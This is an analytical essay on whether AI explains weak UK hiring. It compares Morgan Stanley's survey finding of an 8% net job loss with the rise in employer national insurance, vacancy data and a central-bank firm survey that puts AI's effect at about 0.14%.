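The best support for Hinds came three days after Bloomberg's story, in Davenport and Srinivasan's (2026) Harvard Business Review article, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*. They had surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025. The newsletter *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2% reported large cuts tied to AI they had put to use, according to Cheapism. About ten times as many executives had therefore made large cuts in anticipation of AI as had made them after using it. The 2% leaves out smaller reductions,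 so it can't fairly be compared with the 60% who had made cuts of any size in anticipation. Davenport and Srinivasan advised employers not to base workforce decisions on "AI potential that hasn't been proven yet", as quoted in HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

These executives were describing their own decisions, and their accounts closely match Hinds's charge. But the totals look high, since together they imply that 89% of companies had cut jobs or slowed hiring because of what they expected from AI. When the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, although customer service is among the work companies most often try to automate. Most had kept their headcount steady while serving more customers. The two results can both be true, because a head of customer service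 answers for one department and a chief executive for all of them. Still, such a wide gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affects the answers.

### Cuts that companies regretted

ITPro supported Hinds's argument by citing its earlier story about British leaders who regretted replacing staff with AI. *More than a third of UK tech leaders admit they’ve cut staff* reported that 39% of UK business leaders had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted acting too hastily.

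The figures come from Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), which covered 1,163 senior leaders in the same eight countries and gave no separate result for the UK. About 21% of the leaders, or roughly 250 people, had made redundancies and admitted to "wrong decisions" about them, which might mean that they should have kept everyone or that they dismissed the wrong people. The word "hastily" was ITPro's. A year later, ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* described the same research as showing that a third of UK tech leaders had cut staff and then regretted it, which leaves out the 45% of leaders who had made redundancies but admitted no mistake.

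Orgvue's interviews took place in February and March 2025, so the regrets are about decisions made with the AI of around 2024 and are a poor guide to how managers will feel about cuts made with the much better systems of 2026. Orgvue's 2026 report has no new figure for regret, but it found that 57% of organisations had deployed AI because their competitors had, which supports Hinds's picture of boards acting without much evidence. The report's most striking number, 78%, is harder to use because Orgvue describes it in one place as the share of organisations that have had a project fail or get stuck at the pilot stage, and in another as the share of projects that did so. The difference is large, because a company with 20 AI projects will almost certainly have had at least one failure.

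Rehiring is better evidence of a mistake than regret is, because it costs money. Two surveys have tried to measure it:

- In September 2025 Orgvue surveyed 300 human resources managers in the United States. Of the organisations that had made redundancies because AI promised to save money, 32% had needed to rehire, according to Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026).
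- In February 2026 the outplacement company Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 33% had already refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 36% had refilled more than half, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*.

The rate in the Careerminds survey is about double Orgvue's, so neither figure deserves much weight. Both surveys also concern dismissals rather than decisions not to hire, so they do little to explain Britain's weak hiring.

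Gartner's research from May 2026 is more useful. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same at companies with high returns on investment as at those with modest or negative ones. ITPro's headline that companies "keep regretting" the cuts misdescribed the survey, which asked about returns on investment.

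That supports Hinds's general claim. If boards were waiting for proof, companies with good returns should have cut more than companies with bad ones. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the study, went further, saying that workforce reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return". The survey doesn't quite establish that, because a company with poor returns might have done worse still without the cuts. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes Poitevin as saying that the layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts", which makes the 80% less alarming.

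Early cuts could also destroy the gains companies were counting on. A researcher writing in Fortune in August 2026 argued that layoffs in the name of AI turn the remaining staff against the technology, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the strongest predictors of whether a company becomes more productive with it. This is plausible, since people have little reason to teach a system that may replace them. But if the effect were large, Gartner should have found more cutting among companies with poor returns, and it found almost no difference.

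Gartner also predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. Gartner sells advice on such decisions, and most of this research comes from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. Orgvue concluded that companies needed better workforce planning, which it sells. The training company Multiverse reported in October that businesses were wasting money on AI tools because they had not trained their workers to use them.

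### The case for acting early

Executives could reasonably answer Hinds that waiting for proof can be expensive if they are confident that AI will soon do part of the work. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told shareholders that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". In Deloitte's July survey, 73% of British finance chiefs had become more optimistic about AI, and a sizeable proportion expected productivity gains within 12 months.

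A manager can sensibly stop hiring before AI works, provided that it will work soon, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a new employee would produce work worth £50,000 a year and cost £40,000 a year to employ, and recruiting them and later making them redundant would cost another £10,000 in total, the company would break even after one year. Leaving the post empty would therefore save £5,000 if AI could take over the job after six months, but would cost the company £20,000 if AI took three years.

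The argument is much weaker for dismissing existing staff. The company has already paid to recruit them, and it will have to pay for their redundancy whenever they go. As long as their work is worth more than their pay, it does better to keep them until the AI is ready. A company might still dismiss them early to please investors or free up cash, and ITPro reported that many employers were using redundancies to pay for their initial investment in AI. But those reasons are different from a belief that the gains are close. Since Britain stood out mainly for weak hiring, its companies' behaviour looks easier to defend than "cutting first" suggests.

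The defence depends on how soon the gains arrive. Deloitte's October 2026 survey is the most recent British evidence of what finance chiefs expect. It covered 66 of them between 17 September and 1 October, including 12 from companies in the FTSE 100, the largest on the London stock market, and 25 from the FTSE 250, the next largest. Of those surveyed, 52% expected AI to reduce headcount over the coming year, but only a third expected it to help raise profit margins in that time. Even if everyone who expected better margins also expected job cuts, nearly a fifth of the sample expected cuts without better margins.

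That looks like cutting staff before AI has paid off, but there are other possible explanations. Redundancy payments and software bills can use up the first year's savings, and competition can force a company to pass savings on to customers. The sample is also small. Even if Deloitte had picked its 66 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 52% would be about 12 points either way.

Hinds could fairly cite the 67% who had achieved only a quarter of the change they expected as a sign that companies are planning cuts before most of the work is done. A finance chief could reply that the larger savings are still to come, and that it makes no sense to recruit for jobs that will soon disappear. But companies may not be ready to make those savings. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that in a survey by the consultancy Mercer,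 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to bring at least some job cuts within two years, but only 32% of executives thought their organisations were good at combining people with AI.

Executives have also been too optimistic about timing before. In early 2025, 76% of leaders surveyed by Orgvue were confident that their organisation would be taking full advantage of AI by the end of that year. Orgvue found in 2026 that this had not happened, and 73% now expected it within the coming year. AI has improved a lot since the earlier forecast, so the later one may prove more accurate. But if the date slips by another year, the company in the example above will lose a further £10,000 on every post it has left empty.

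## The view that labour costs and a weak economy explain most of the losses

British companies also had reasons unrelated to AI to leave posts empty. AlphaWise interviewed executives in October 2025 about the previous twelve months. During roughly that period, the government announced and introduced a large rise in employer national insurance, the minimum wage rose sharply, and the economy grew slowly. On this view, employers would have hired fewer people that year even without AI, and the executives blamed AI for losses that mostly had other causes.

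### Dearer staff and slow growth

On 6 April 2025 the rate of employer National Insurance rose from 13.8% to 15%, and employers began paying it on each employee's earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100. The government expected these changes to raise nearly £24 billion a year, according to its policy paper *Changes to the Class 1 National Insurance Contributions Secondary Threshold* (2024). The minimum wage for most adults rose by 6.7% in the same month and by another 4.1% in April 2026, according to the Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

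The lower threshold affected part-time and low-paid jobs most. The table uses official rates to show what three employees would have cost before and after April 2025. It leaves out pension contributions and the allowance that small employers can set against the tax.

| Employee | Yearly cost before | Yearly cost after | Total rise | Rise from the tax alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, 37.5 hours a week | £24,131 | £26,631 | 10.4% | 3.2% |
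| Minimum wage, 16 hours a week | £9,576 | £10,933 | 14.2% | 6.5% |
| Salary of £60,000 | £67,024 | £68,250 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

These increases followed several others. Oxford Economics' *What the rise in NICs means for the UK labour market* (2025) estimated that the cost of employing a full-time minimum-wage worker rose 44% between 2021 and 2025.

Some of the companies surveyed therefore had much more reason than others to stop hiring. Supermarkets, which belong to one of the survey's five industries, employ many part-timers on low pay. Car makers generally pay well above the minimum wage, yet the car industry reported the largest net job loss in Europe. Weak sales, which Fletcher suggested as a cause, explain that loss better than labour costs do.

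Forecasters did not expect the tax to destroy a great many jobs. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, thought it would reduce labour supply by the equivalent of about 50,000 people working average hours, and that the cost to businesses would lower wages and profits. Oxford Economics modelled a loss of 55,000 jobs and a 0.2 percentage point rise in unemployment. Payrolls fell by 121,000 during 2025, so the modelled loss would account for a little under half of it.

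The models may have underestimated the effect. Oxford Economics itself warned that it could be larger, because the tax and the minimum wage were rising together when profits were already low. The Bank of England's regional agents, who talk to businesses around the country, later reported that more companies than expected had reduced headcount in response, according to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November.

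The Decision Maker Panel is the Bank of England's monthly survey of senior executives at about 2,500 UK companies. In its results for the three months to November 2025, employment was growing at about 2.1% in companies that said they had not reduced staff because of the tax rise, and shrinking by 4.5% in those that said they had.

The 6.6-point gap doesn't measure the tax's effect, because companies that say they have cut staff will naturally show worse employment figures than those that say they haven't, and a company already in trouble is more likely to cut when its tax bill rises. The change over time is better evidence. Employment growth held steady at the companies that reported no cuts and fell sharply at those that did, as one would expect if something new had hit the second group. But the panel's executives were explaining their own decisions, just as Morgan Stanley's were, so anyone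 who dismisses the 8% because managers can't reliably say why they cut jobs should be equally doubtful about these figures.

Slow growth added to the pressure. The Bank of England estimated in February 2026 that underlying growth had been 0.1% in the last quarter of 2025, and that underlying employment had been flat for a year. Even growth that slow would normally have created some jobs, and the Bank blamed the shortfall on the higher tax and minimum wage. The Bank was explaining the national figures rather than the survey, but it described the same behaviour. Most companies were reducing headcount by not replacing people who left, and there were few large rounds of redundancies.

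### The charge that AI is a cover story

Some critics go further and suspect that companies blame AI for job cuts they know have another cause, which Fortune (2026) calls "AI washing". The forecasting company Oxford Economics made this accusation on 7 January 2026, 19 days before Bloomberg reported Morgan Stanley's survey, so it was not responding to the survey. ITPro later discussed the two together.

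In *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), Oxford Economics accepted that AI may already have eliminated some jobs in vulnerable industries, but saw no sign that employers were replacing workers with it on a significant scale. It also doubted that AI would raise unemployment much over the next few years. The company suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Attributing layoffs to AI makes a firm look modern and spares it from admitting that it hired too many people or lost customers, which would make it look badly run. ITPro quoted Ben May, Oxford Economics' director of global macro research, on the findings.

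The evidence came from the US, where employers attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the cuts they announced, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quoted Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, who said that companies announcing AI layoffs were often, on a closer reading, describing what they expected AI to do. "They're just hoping," he said. Rebecca Hinds made a similar complaint about boards that cut first and measure later.

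Companies cited AI for 4.5% of announced job cuts. That figure supports Oxford Economics' first claim, that AI was a minor cause of job losses, much better than its second, that companies were using AI as an excuse. If the excuse were widespread, companies would probably have cited AI more often, though Oxford Economics suspected only "some firms" of using it.

The charge is also hard to apply to Morgan Stanley's survey. Telling shareholders about AI savings may raise a company's share price, but answering an online questionnaire won't, because the bank publishes only averages. British companies stood out for leaving posts unfilled and not hiring new people, which companies seldom announce. And American executives, who have at least as much reason to impress investors, reported that AI had added jobs. Some executives may have repeated, or come to believe, a story their company had already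 told in public. That would make the 8% too high, but it wouldn't explain why Britain came out worst.

Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were already replacing workers at scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and in January it generally wasn't. The company added that this could change quickly. Productivity growth did speed up in Britain during 2026, though AI may not have been the cause.

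### Why Britain differs from the United States

Fletcher put the British result down mainly to low hiring, and the American net gain of 2% to hiring related to AI. On Morgan Stanley's podcast, she accepted part of the labour-cost argument, saying that higher costs might be amplifying AI's effect and that the two were hard to separate. If she was right, AI was still having some effect on jobs.

A company that becomes 11% more productive can make the same amount with fewer people, or keep its staff and make more. Keeping them makes sense only if customers will buy the extra output and the staff are worth their cost. American companies had a faster-growing economy to sell into and no equivalent of Britain's new tax bill. British companies had weaker demand and more expensive staff, so it made sense for them to use the same gain to employ fewer people. This would explain why similar productivity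 gains went with such different results on jobs.

Labour costs and a weak economy could account for a large part of Britain's 8% net job loss. The other four countries in the survey had an average net loss of 3.25%. If Britain's tax, minimum wage and slow growth were responsible for all of the difference, they would explain 4.75 of the 8 points, or about 60%, and AI would have cut about the same share of jobs in Britain as in the other countries.

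That calculation assumes that nothing else set Britain apart, which the other countries' results give some reason to doubt. Japan reported a net loss of 7% without Britain's tax rise. Germany's economy had been close to stagnation for about three years, but German companies took on new hires equal to 20% of their jobs, against 15% in Britain. Slow growth alone therefore doesn't produce the British result. The American companies in the survey were adding jobs, but Lichtenberg reported that economists were describing the US labour market too as "low-hire, low-fire", which complicates the contrast with Britain.

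Morgan Stanley's second survey tests the labour-cost argument more directly. It covered industries such as banking, software and consulting, where few people earn the minimum wage and the tax rise added relatively little to the cost of each employee. If labour costs were the main difference between Britain and Germany, the gap between them should have been smaller in these industries, but it was larger. British companies reported a net loss of 6% and German companies a net gain of 1%, a gap of seven points compared with four in the first survey. The bank hasn't published the number of companies behind either figure, so the widening could be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that the minimum wage was the main cause. Weak demand could still be part of the explanation.

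### When a lost job has more than one cause

Many people who cite labour costs do not rule out AI as a factor. The mortgage broker Justin Moy, in the remark that Insurance Journal reprinted from Bloomberg, said smaller businesses were turning to AI and outsourcing because of labour costs. Moy gave no figures, and outsourcing moves a job to another employer, sometimes abroad, without any need for AI. But his explanation is consistent with ordinary economics, since alternatives to staff become more attractive when staff become more expensive.

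The Bank of England heard the same from its agents' business contacts. In February it reported that labour had become more expensive relative to equipment and software, which gave companies more reason to invest in labour-saving technology. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, similarly said in October that AI and high employment costs were together encouraging companies to expand with fewer roles.

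The government gave the smallest businesses some protection by raising the allowance that employers can set against national insurance from £5,000 to £10,500 a year. On the figures in the table above, a business with one or two full-time minimum-wage workers would have paid no national insurance before or after April 2025. A business with three to five would have paid less than before, and one with six or more would have paid more. All of them still had to pay the higher wages. Moy's argument therefore applies better to a company with 30 staff than to one with three.

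If labour costs and AI jointly cause job losses, a survey that asks executives to attribute losses to AI cannot separate their effects. For example, the full-time minimum-wage worker in the table cost £24,131 a year before April 2025 and £26,631 afterwards. Suppose the work is worth £28,000 to the company, and an AI tool and a few hours of a colleague's time could do it for £26,000. The worker is the cheaper option until April, when the increase makes AI cheaper, so the company doesn't fill the post when the worker leaves.

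AI caused that loss, because without it the company would still have paid £26,631 for work worth £28,000. The tax rise also caused it, because with only the minimum wage increase the worker would have cost £25,839, which is less than the AI. The minimum wage increase caused it too, because with only the tax rise the worker would have cost £24,904. If AlphaWise had asked the manager whether AI had removed the job, and the Decision Maker Panel had asked whether the tax had, an honest manager would have said yes to both. Adding up those answers would give two lost jobs, or three with a question about the minimum wage, when the company has lost one.

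There is no correct way to divide a lost job between its causes, so rewording the survey question would not solve the problem. Researchers can instead compare companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. Both kinds paid the higher tax, so a difference in their hiring would be better evidence of AI's effect. AlphaWise couldn't make that comparison because it interviewed only companies that had used AI for at least a year.

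The labour-cost explanation may be less reassuring than it sounds. In the same example, if the cost of the AI tool falls to £23,000, the company will prefer it even at the old tax rate and minimum wage. In that case, the higher labour costs of 2025 brought the job loss forward by a year or two, and cutting the tax later would not bring the job back.

### Vacancies for AI-exposed jobs

Job advertisements can help test the explanations without asking executives for their reasons. If AI was holding back hiring, vacancies should have fallen most in jobs that AI can help to do. Bloomberg found that vacancies had fallen 37% since 2022 in AI-exposed jobs and 26% in others.

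Most of the fall had nothing to do with exposure to AI. If vacancies in the exposed jobs had followed those in other jobs, they would still have dropped by 26%. That leaves 11 points, less than a third of the total fall, to be explained by AI or anything else specific to those jobs. Exposed jobs had about 15% fewer vacancies than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest.

Edward Egan, an economist at the Bank of England, found a wider gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. His post on the staff blog Bank Underground, *Generative AI*, divided occupations into five groups by exposure. New online vacancies in the most exposed group had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed group. This confirms Bloomberg's result less strongly than it appears to, because both analyses used the same experimental vacancy data from the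 ONS.

The tax and the minimum wage are poor explanations for the gap. They should have reduced vacancies most in shops, bars and care homes, whereas the jobs exposed to AI tend to be office jobs with higher pay. The employee on £60,000 in the table cost only 1.8% more to employ from April 2025, and much of the fall in vacancies came before then.

A weak economy is a more serious alternative explanation. Egan warned that occupations exposed to AI might suffer more in a slowdown, and that the figures showed correlation, not causation. Companies often postpone software projects and consulting contracts when money is tight. The decline began in the middle of 2022, when employers were competing hard for staff. Technology companies had been recruiting heavily since the pandemic, so the jobs that had grown most had the most room to shrink. ChatGPT came out only that November, and companies then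 needed time to put such tools to use, so AI can't have caused the first part of the decline.

Studies that try to deal with these problems find smaller effects. Egan cites Henseke and colleagues (2025), who estimated that by mid-2025 British job postings in exposed occupations were 5.5% lower than they would have been if pre-ChatGPT trends had continued. That is about a third of the 15% gap in Bloomberg's figures, although the two studies define exposure differently. Egan also cites Teeselink (2025), who found that highly exposed British companies had reduced employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, and had become 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Teeselink's result is more useful for judging the survey because it compares companies under the same tax system, but it cannot rule out that exposed companies had lost more business than others.

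Egan concluded that AI was probably amplifying a slowdown that had other causes, whereas Fletcher had said that labour costs were amplifying the effect of AI. The evidence available at the time was not enough to show which of them was right.

The vacancy gap also mainly concerns office jobs, which were not the first survey's focus. Someone could therefore accept that AI was reducing demand for software developers and still think that the cost of employing shop staff explained much of the 8% loss.

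### Growth without hiring in 2026

If a weak economy was the main cause, hiring should have recovered once growth did. Growth surprised forecasters by recovering during 2026, despite a conflict in the Middle East that had pushed up energy prices. In November the Bank of England expected the economy to be about 2.2% larger in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, compared with growth of a little under 1% in 2025.

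Hiring did not pick up, even though the economy was stronger than in January. Employers had 690,000 vacancies between August and October, the fewest outside the pandemic since 2014, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). That was 44,000 fewer than the figure published in January. Payrolls fell by another 34,000 in October, on a provisional estimate reported in ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026). Employment at companies in the Decision Maker Panel was 0.6% lower in the three months to November than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK businesses anticipate persistent pricing pressures* (2026).

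Unemployment nevertheless fell, from 5.1% in the figures published in January to 4.6% in the three months to September. In February the Bank had expected it to reach 5.3% by the middle of the year. The share of working-age people in employment rose from 75.1% to 75.4% over the year, according to Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*. These figures are compatible with weak hiring, because few companies were making people redundant and lower immigration meant that fewer new workers were looking for jobs. Payroll figures also leave out the self-employed, and the household survey behind the unemployment rate has a low response rate and has been volatile. Popowicz (2026), in *BoE deputy signals more hikes in ‘low-hire, low-fire’ dynamic*, reports that Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank, described a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in November, and adds that the headline figures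 hid young people's difficulties.

Weak hiring alongside faster growth counts against slow growth as the main explanation. It favours causes that continue in a recovery, such as expensive labour and AI.

Some evidence from 2026 points towards labour costs. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) for October reports that the fall in vacancies came mainly from smaller companies, which continued to suggest that higher labour costs might be stopping them from recruiting. In Morgan Stanley's survey, the smallest companies had reported that AI added jobs. If AI were the main reason for the fall in vacancies, we would expect larger companies to lead it. Vigar also quotes Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, who said that hospitality and retail had lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Both industries depend heavily on low-paid staff, and AI cannot readily take over jobs such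 as waiting tables.

But the pressure from labour costs should have eased during the year. The minimum wage rose less in 2026 than in 2025, and the Bank of England thought the tax rise was having less effect on employers' attitude to hiring. A defender of the labour-cost explanation can reply that the tax remains, and that a post that stopped being worth its cost in 2025 doesn't become worth it again just because costs are rising more slowly.

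The Bank mainly favoured a third explanation, that companies were running down the surplus staff they had kept after the pandemic and so could produce more without hiring. Andrew Bailey had told MPs the same in February. Output per worker had recently been growing at about 1.5% a year, faster than the 1% the Bank regards as normal. By Oxford Economics' test, this could have been a sign of AI, but productivity had also picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, where AI can do less of the work. In information and communication, which is heavily exposed to AI, productivity growth had not risen above its pre-pandemic average. The Bank estimated that AI had added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to national productivity growth.

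Companies visited by its agents did report that AI made them less likely to hire people or replace those who left, but not much more likely to dismiss anyone. British executives had told AlphaWise nearly the same thing a year earlier. If companies respond this way, AI would slow hiring without causing a rise in redundancies. However, the agents' reports are anecdotal and do not say how many jobs were affected.

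The industries that grew in 2026 were also not the ones cutting the most staff, so the recovery is a weaker test of this view than it first appears. In the three months to August the economy grew by 0.7%, and services that businesses sell to each other, such as information technology, contributed 0.6 percentage points of that. The Bank attributed just under a fifth of all growth since the start of the year to new activity related to AI, mostly developing and installing the technology. Growth of this kind does little to help restaurants afford staff, so national output can rise while they go on cutting jobs for the reasons they had in 2025.

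The Bank's explanation should become easier to check. Some of the companies its agents visit say they have cut staff as far as they can. If many others have too, companies will have to recruit when they want to produce more, unless AI can do the extra work. But the Bank expects growth to slow in 2027 as energy costs and higher interest rates take effect, and companies with fewer orders would then have another reason not to hire.

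## Whether the 8% figure holds for British firms in general

A much larger survey, which began a month after AlphaWise's interviews, gives good reason to doubt that the figure is as high as 8%. British executives in that survey thought AI had reduced employment at their companies by about 0.14% over three years. Most people who reacted to the 8% figure argued about its cause and did not question its size.

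### A larger survey of executives

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports how nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered the same questions about AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The team included economists from the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They added the questions to business surveys that these central banks already ran, and to one run by Macquarie University in Australia. The British answers came from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which includes companies that don't use AI and has a mix of industries that matches the economy's.

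In Britain, 89% of executives said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous three years. The same share said it had not changed their productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. On average, executives reported that AI had reduced jobs by 0.14% and raised productivity by 0.29%. Over the next three years, they expected it to reduce jobs by 1.36% and raise productivity by 1.86%.

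The table sets these results beside AlphaWise's. Australia has two AlphaWise figures because press reports disagreed.

| Country | AlphaWise: jobs, one year | Yotzov and colleagues: jobs, past three years | Jobs, next three years | Productivity, past three years | Productivity, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −8% | −0.14% | −1.36% | +0.29% | +1.86% |
| United States | +2% | −0.09% | −1.19% | +0.24% | +2.25% |
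| Germany | −4% | +0.07% | −0.06% | +0.24% | +0.87% |
| Australia | −4% or −2% | +0.32% | +0.05% | +0.49% | +0.92% |

Britain had the worst result for jobs in both surveys, which slightly supports Morgan Stanley's finding. But in the central banks' survey, Britain was only 0.05 points behind the United States, and the other countries were in a different order. American companies did best in AlphaWise's survey and second worst in the central banks' survey.

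AlphaWise's British executives reported an average productivity gain of 11.5%, about 40 times the panel's 0.29%. For jobs, the AlphaWise figure is nearly 60 times the panel's. Any explanation has to cover both gaps. If executives had blamed AI for cuts that labour costs had caused, that would explain the gap in jobs much better than the gap in productivity.

### Could the panel have missed large cuts?

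The panel's executives chose from five answers, ranging from an increase in jobs of more than 5% to a cut of more than 5%, instead of giving exact figures. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues scored every change above 5% as 7.5% and every smaller change as 2.5%. If 89 out of 100 companies of equal size reported no effect, six reported small cuts, one reported a large cut and four reported small increases, the scores would add up to −12.5. The average would be a loss of 0.125%, which is close to the actual British result.

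This method understates very large cuts. If the one company with a large cut had cut half its staff, the true average loss would be 0.55%, more than four times the calculated figure.

But the scoring can understate job losses only so far, because 89% reported no effect. If all of the remaining 11% had reported large cuts, the average loss would have been only about 0.8%. If they had all actually cut a fifth of their jobs, it would have been 2.2%. For the average to reach 8%, they would have had to cut 73%. The panel gives more weight to companies with more employees, so this would mean that employers of about a ninth of the workforce had lost nearly three-quarters of their staff to AI. Losses on that scale would have caused a surge in redundancies, and there was none.

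Official payroll figures also rule out an 8% loss across the country, which would be about 2.4 million jobs. ONS figures published in April 2026 showed payrolls down 74,000 over the year, according to Pound Sterling Live. The panel's result of a 0.14% loss is much more consistent with that, since it would be about 42,000 jobs over three years if it held for every employer.

Payroll data can't show whether 8% was right for the kind of company AlphaWise interviewed. If those companies employed about 925,000 people, or 3% of all employees, an 8% loss would account for the whole fall of 74,000, assuming employment elsewhere didn't change. If employment elsewhere grew, they could have employed more people and still lost 8% of their jobs. So Morgan Stanley's figure could be correct for experienced AI users in five industries, even though it is badly wrong for Britain as a whole. Whether it is correct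 for them depends on why the two surveys disagree.

### Differences that other data can measure

AlphaWise interviewed only companies that had used AI for at least a year, while the panel includes companies that have never used it. In the panel, 71% of British companies were using some form of AI. If all of the job losses happened at those companies, their average loss was 0.20%, compared with 0.14% across all British companies in the panel.

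Requiring a year's experience with AI is a stricter test, but 61% of the panel's companies were already using AI between February and April 2025. If all the losses were at those companies, they would have lost an average of 0.23% of their jobs. For the average to reach 8%, the companies responsible for the whole net loss would have to employ less than 2% of the workforce. That is possible only if AlphaWise defined AI use much more narrowly than the panel did, or happened to survey an unusual group of users.

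The British Chambers of Commerce's *Half of SMEs Using AI* reports another survey, in which 95% of small and medium-sized companies that used AI said it had made no difference to the size of their workforce over the past year. Even if the other 5% had all dismissed their entire staff, the average loss per company would have been 5%. This is strong evidence against 8% as a typical result for smaller users of AI. It is not evidence about large companies, and AlphaWise found its biggest losses at companies with 501 to 1,000 staff.

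Morgan Stanley picked industries where its analysts expected AI to have an effect soon. If those industries were unusual, the panel's companies in the same industries should report larger job losses than the panel's other companies. The table compares AlphaWise's results for Europe (Britain and Germany) with the panel's results for the most similar British industries.

| AlphaWise industry | Net change in one year, Europe | Nearest industry in the panel | Past three years, UK | Next three years, UK |
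|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and components | −13% | Manufacturing | −0.1% | −1.3% |
| Transport | −3% | Transport and storage | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| Consumer staples retail | −6% to −7% | Wholesale and retail | −0.1% | −2.0% |
| Health care | −6% to −7% | Health | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Real estate | −6% to −7% | Real estate | +0.1% | −1.2% |

The panel's five results average a loss of 0.1%, slightly smaller than for British companies as a whole. AI was also less common in these industries, where between 66% and 73% of companies used it, than in finance (86%) or professional and scientific services (87%). The choice of industries therefore explains almost none of the gap, although the panel's categories are broader. Its manufacturing category includes food and furniture as well as cars, so the average could hide a severe loss among car makers.

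Transport is the only industry where the two surveys come close. If all of the panel's 0.4% loss fell on the 73% of transport companies that used AI, those companies lost about 0.55%. If the scoring also hid some very large cuts and the true figure was four times higher, their loss would be 2.2%. That is not far below AlphaWise's 3%, though the panel's figure covers three years and AlphaWise's covers one. The same generous assumptions would raise the loss in wholesale and retail to only about 0.6%, a tenth of AlphaWise's figure for that industry.

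**Company size.** Only part of this difference can be measured. The panel covers companies with at least ten employees, and half of them have about 100 or more. Its average also gives more weight to large employers. If big companies had lost a lot of jobs to AI, the losses should have been easier to see in the panel than in a survey that counts every company equally.

Yotzov and colleagues did not publish past job losses by company size, but they did analyse what British companies expected. Larger companies expected AI to eliminate a larger share of their jobs, which is consistent with AlphaWise's results, but the difference was small. A company with 750 employees expected a loss about 0.7 percentage points greater over three years than an otherwise similar company with 25. AlphaWise found a gap of 19 points in a single year between companies with under 50 staff and those with 501 to 1,000.

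Selecting companies that use AI also skews the sample towards larger ones, because they are more likely to use it. In June 2026, 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten, according to the Office for National Statistics. AlphaWise's sample may have leaned further towards mid-sized companies, but the bank has not published a breakdown of the British companies by size.

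AlphaWise asked about one year and the panel about three, which makes the disagreement worse. The panel's three years include almost all of AlphaWise's twelve months. A company that lost 8% of its jobs to AI in those twelve months should have reported a cut of more than 5% to the panel, unless AI had added jobs there in the previous two years. Executives may forget earlier changes, but that would hardly affect their answers about the most recent year. The British Chambers of Commerce also asked about a single year, and almost all the companies it surveyed reported no effect.

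### Differences that outsiders cannot measure

The wording of the questions could greatly affect the results. The panel asked how AI had "affected the number of employees in your business", and executives could answer that it had no effect. AlphaWise's published results give separate percentages for jobs eliminated, jobs left unfilled and new hires, but Morgan Stanley has not released the survey questions.

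Some of the executives AlphaWise surveyed may have reported all of their departures and hires, including those unrelated to AI. British companies said they had lost 23% of jobs and added 15% in new hires, which is a lot of change for AI to have caused in twelve months. It looks more like ordinary staff turnover. If so, the 8% measures how much their companies shrank for any reason. This can't be the whole explanation, because companies that shrank by 8% would still have been unusual in a country where payrolls hardly changed. Anyone who had the questionnaire could quickly judge whether executives were likely to have answered this way.

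The panel's question may lead executives to understate AI's effect on jobs. In early 2026, businesses were using AI and automation to "reduce the need for headcount growth", according to the Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026). Suppose a company with 100 employees would have hired three more people but used AI instead. It still has 100 employees, so its finance chief might well say that AI had no effect. The Chambers' question about workforce size has the same problem.

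Hidden losses of this kind are unlikely to be close to 8%. For that to happen, the average company would have had to plan to expand its workforce by about 8% in a year when the economy grew by around 1%. The panel's executives also seem willing to say when something has led to job losses. When the Bank asked them about the payroll tax, many said they had cut staff because of it.

Wording can change the answer even to a question as simple as whether a company uses AI. The panel found that 71% of British companies used AI at the end of 2025, while *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), put the figure at about 25% of businesses in late December. This is partly because the ONS figure includes very small businesses and the panel gives more weight to big ones. But even among businesses with ten or more employees, the ONS found only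 about 35% using AI in June 2026. If two official surveys can differ this much on AI use, surveys that ask how many jobs AI has eliminated will differ too.

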